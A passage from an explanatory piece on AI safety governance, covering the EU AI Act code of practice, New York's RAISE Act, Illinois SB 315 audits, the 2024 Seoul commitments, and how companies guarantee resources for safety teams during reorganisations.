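Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but can show compliance in other ways. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

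New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

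Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find that nobody now does a job described in the framework. But if the company dissolved the team just after the previous audit, nearly a year could pass before the auditor found out, and the company might have released several models by then.

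### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out its safety commitments. OpenAI signed within days of disbanding its Superalignment team, which had not received the compute it was promised. The commitments do not define "sufficient resources", and nobody can penalise a company for breaking them.

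Anthropic's rules make its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that safety work gets enough resources, so staff have someone to complain to if a reorganisation leaves them short. Google gave assurances about compute and headcount to the responsibility team it moved, but has not published them in a form outsiders could check. Neither commitment requires the company to assess a reorganisation beforehand or to announce it.

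A company could add that obligation to its safety framework without waiting for a new law. Under SB 53, it would then have to meet the obligation or risk a fine, unless it changed the framework and published its reasons.
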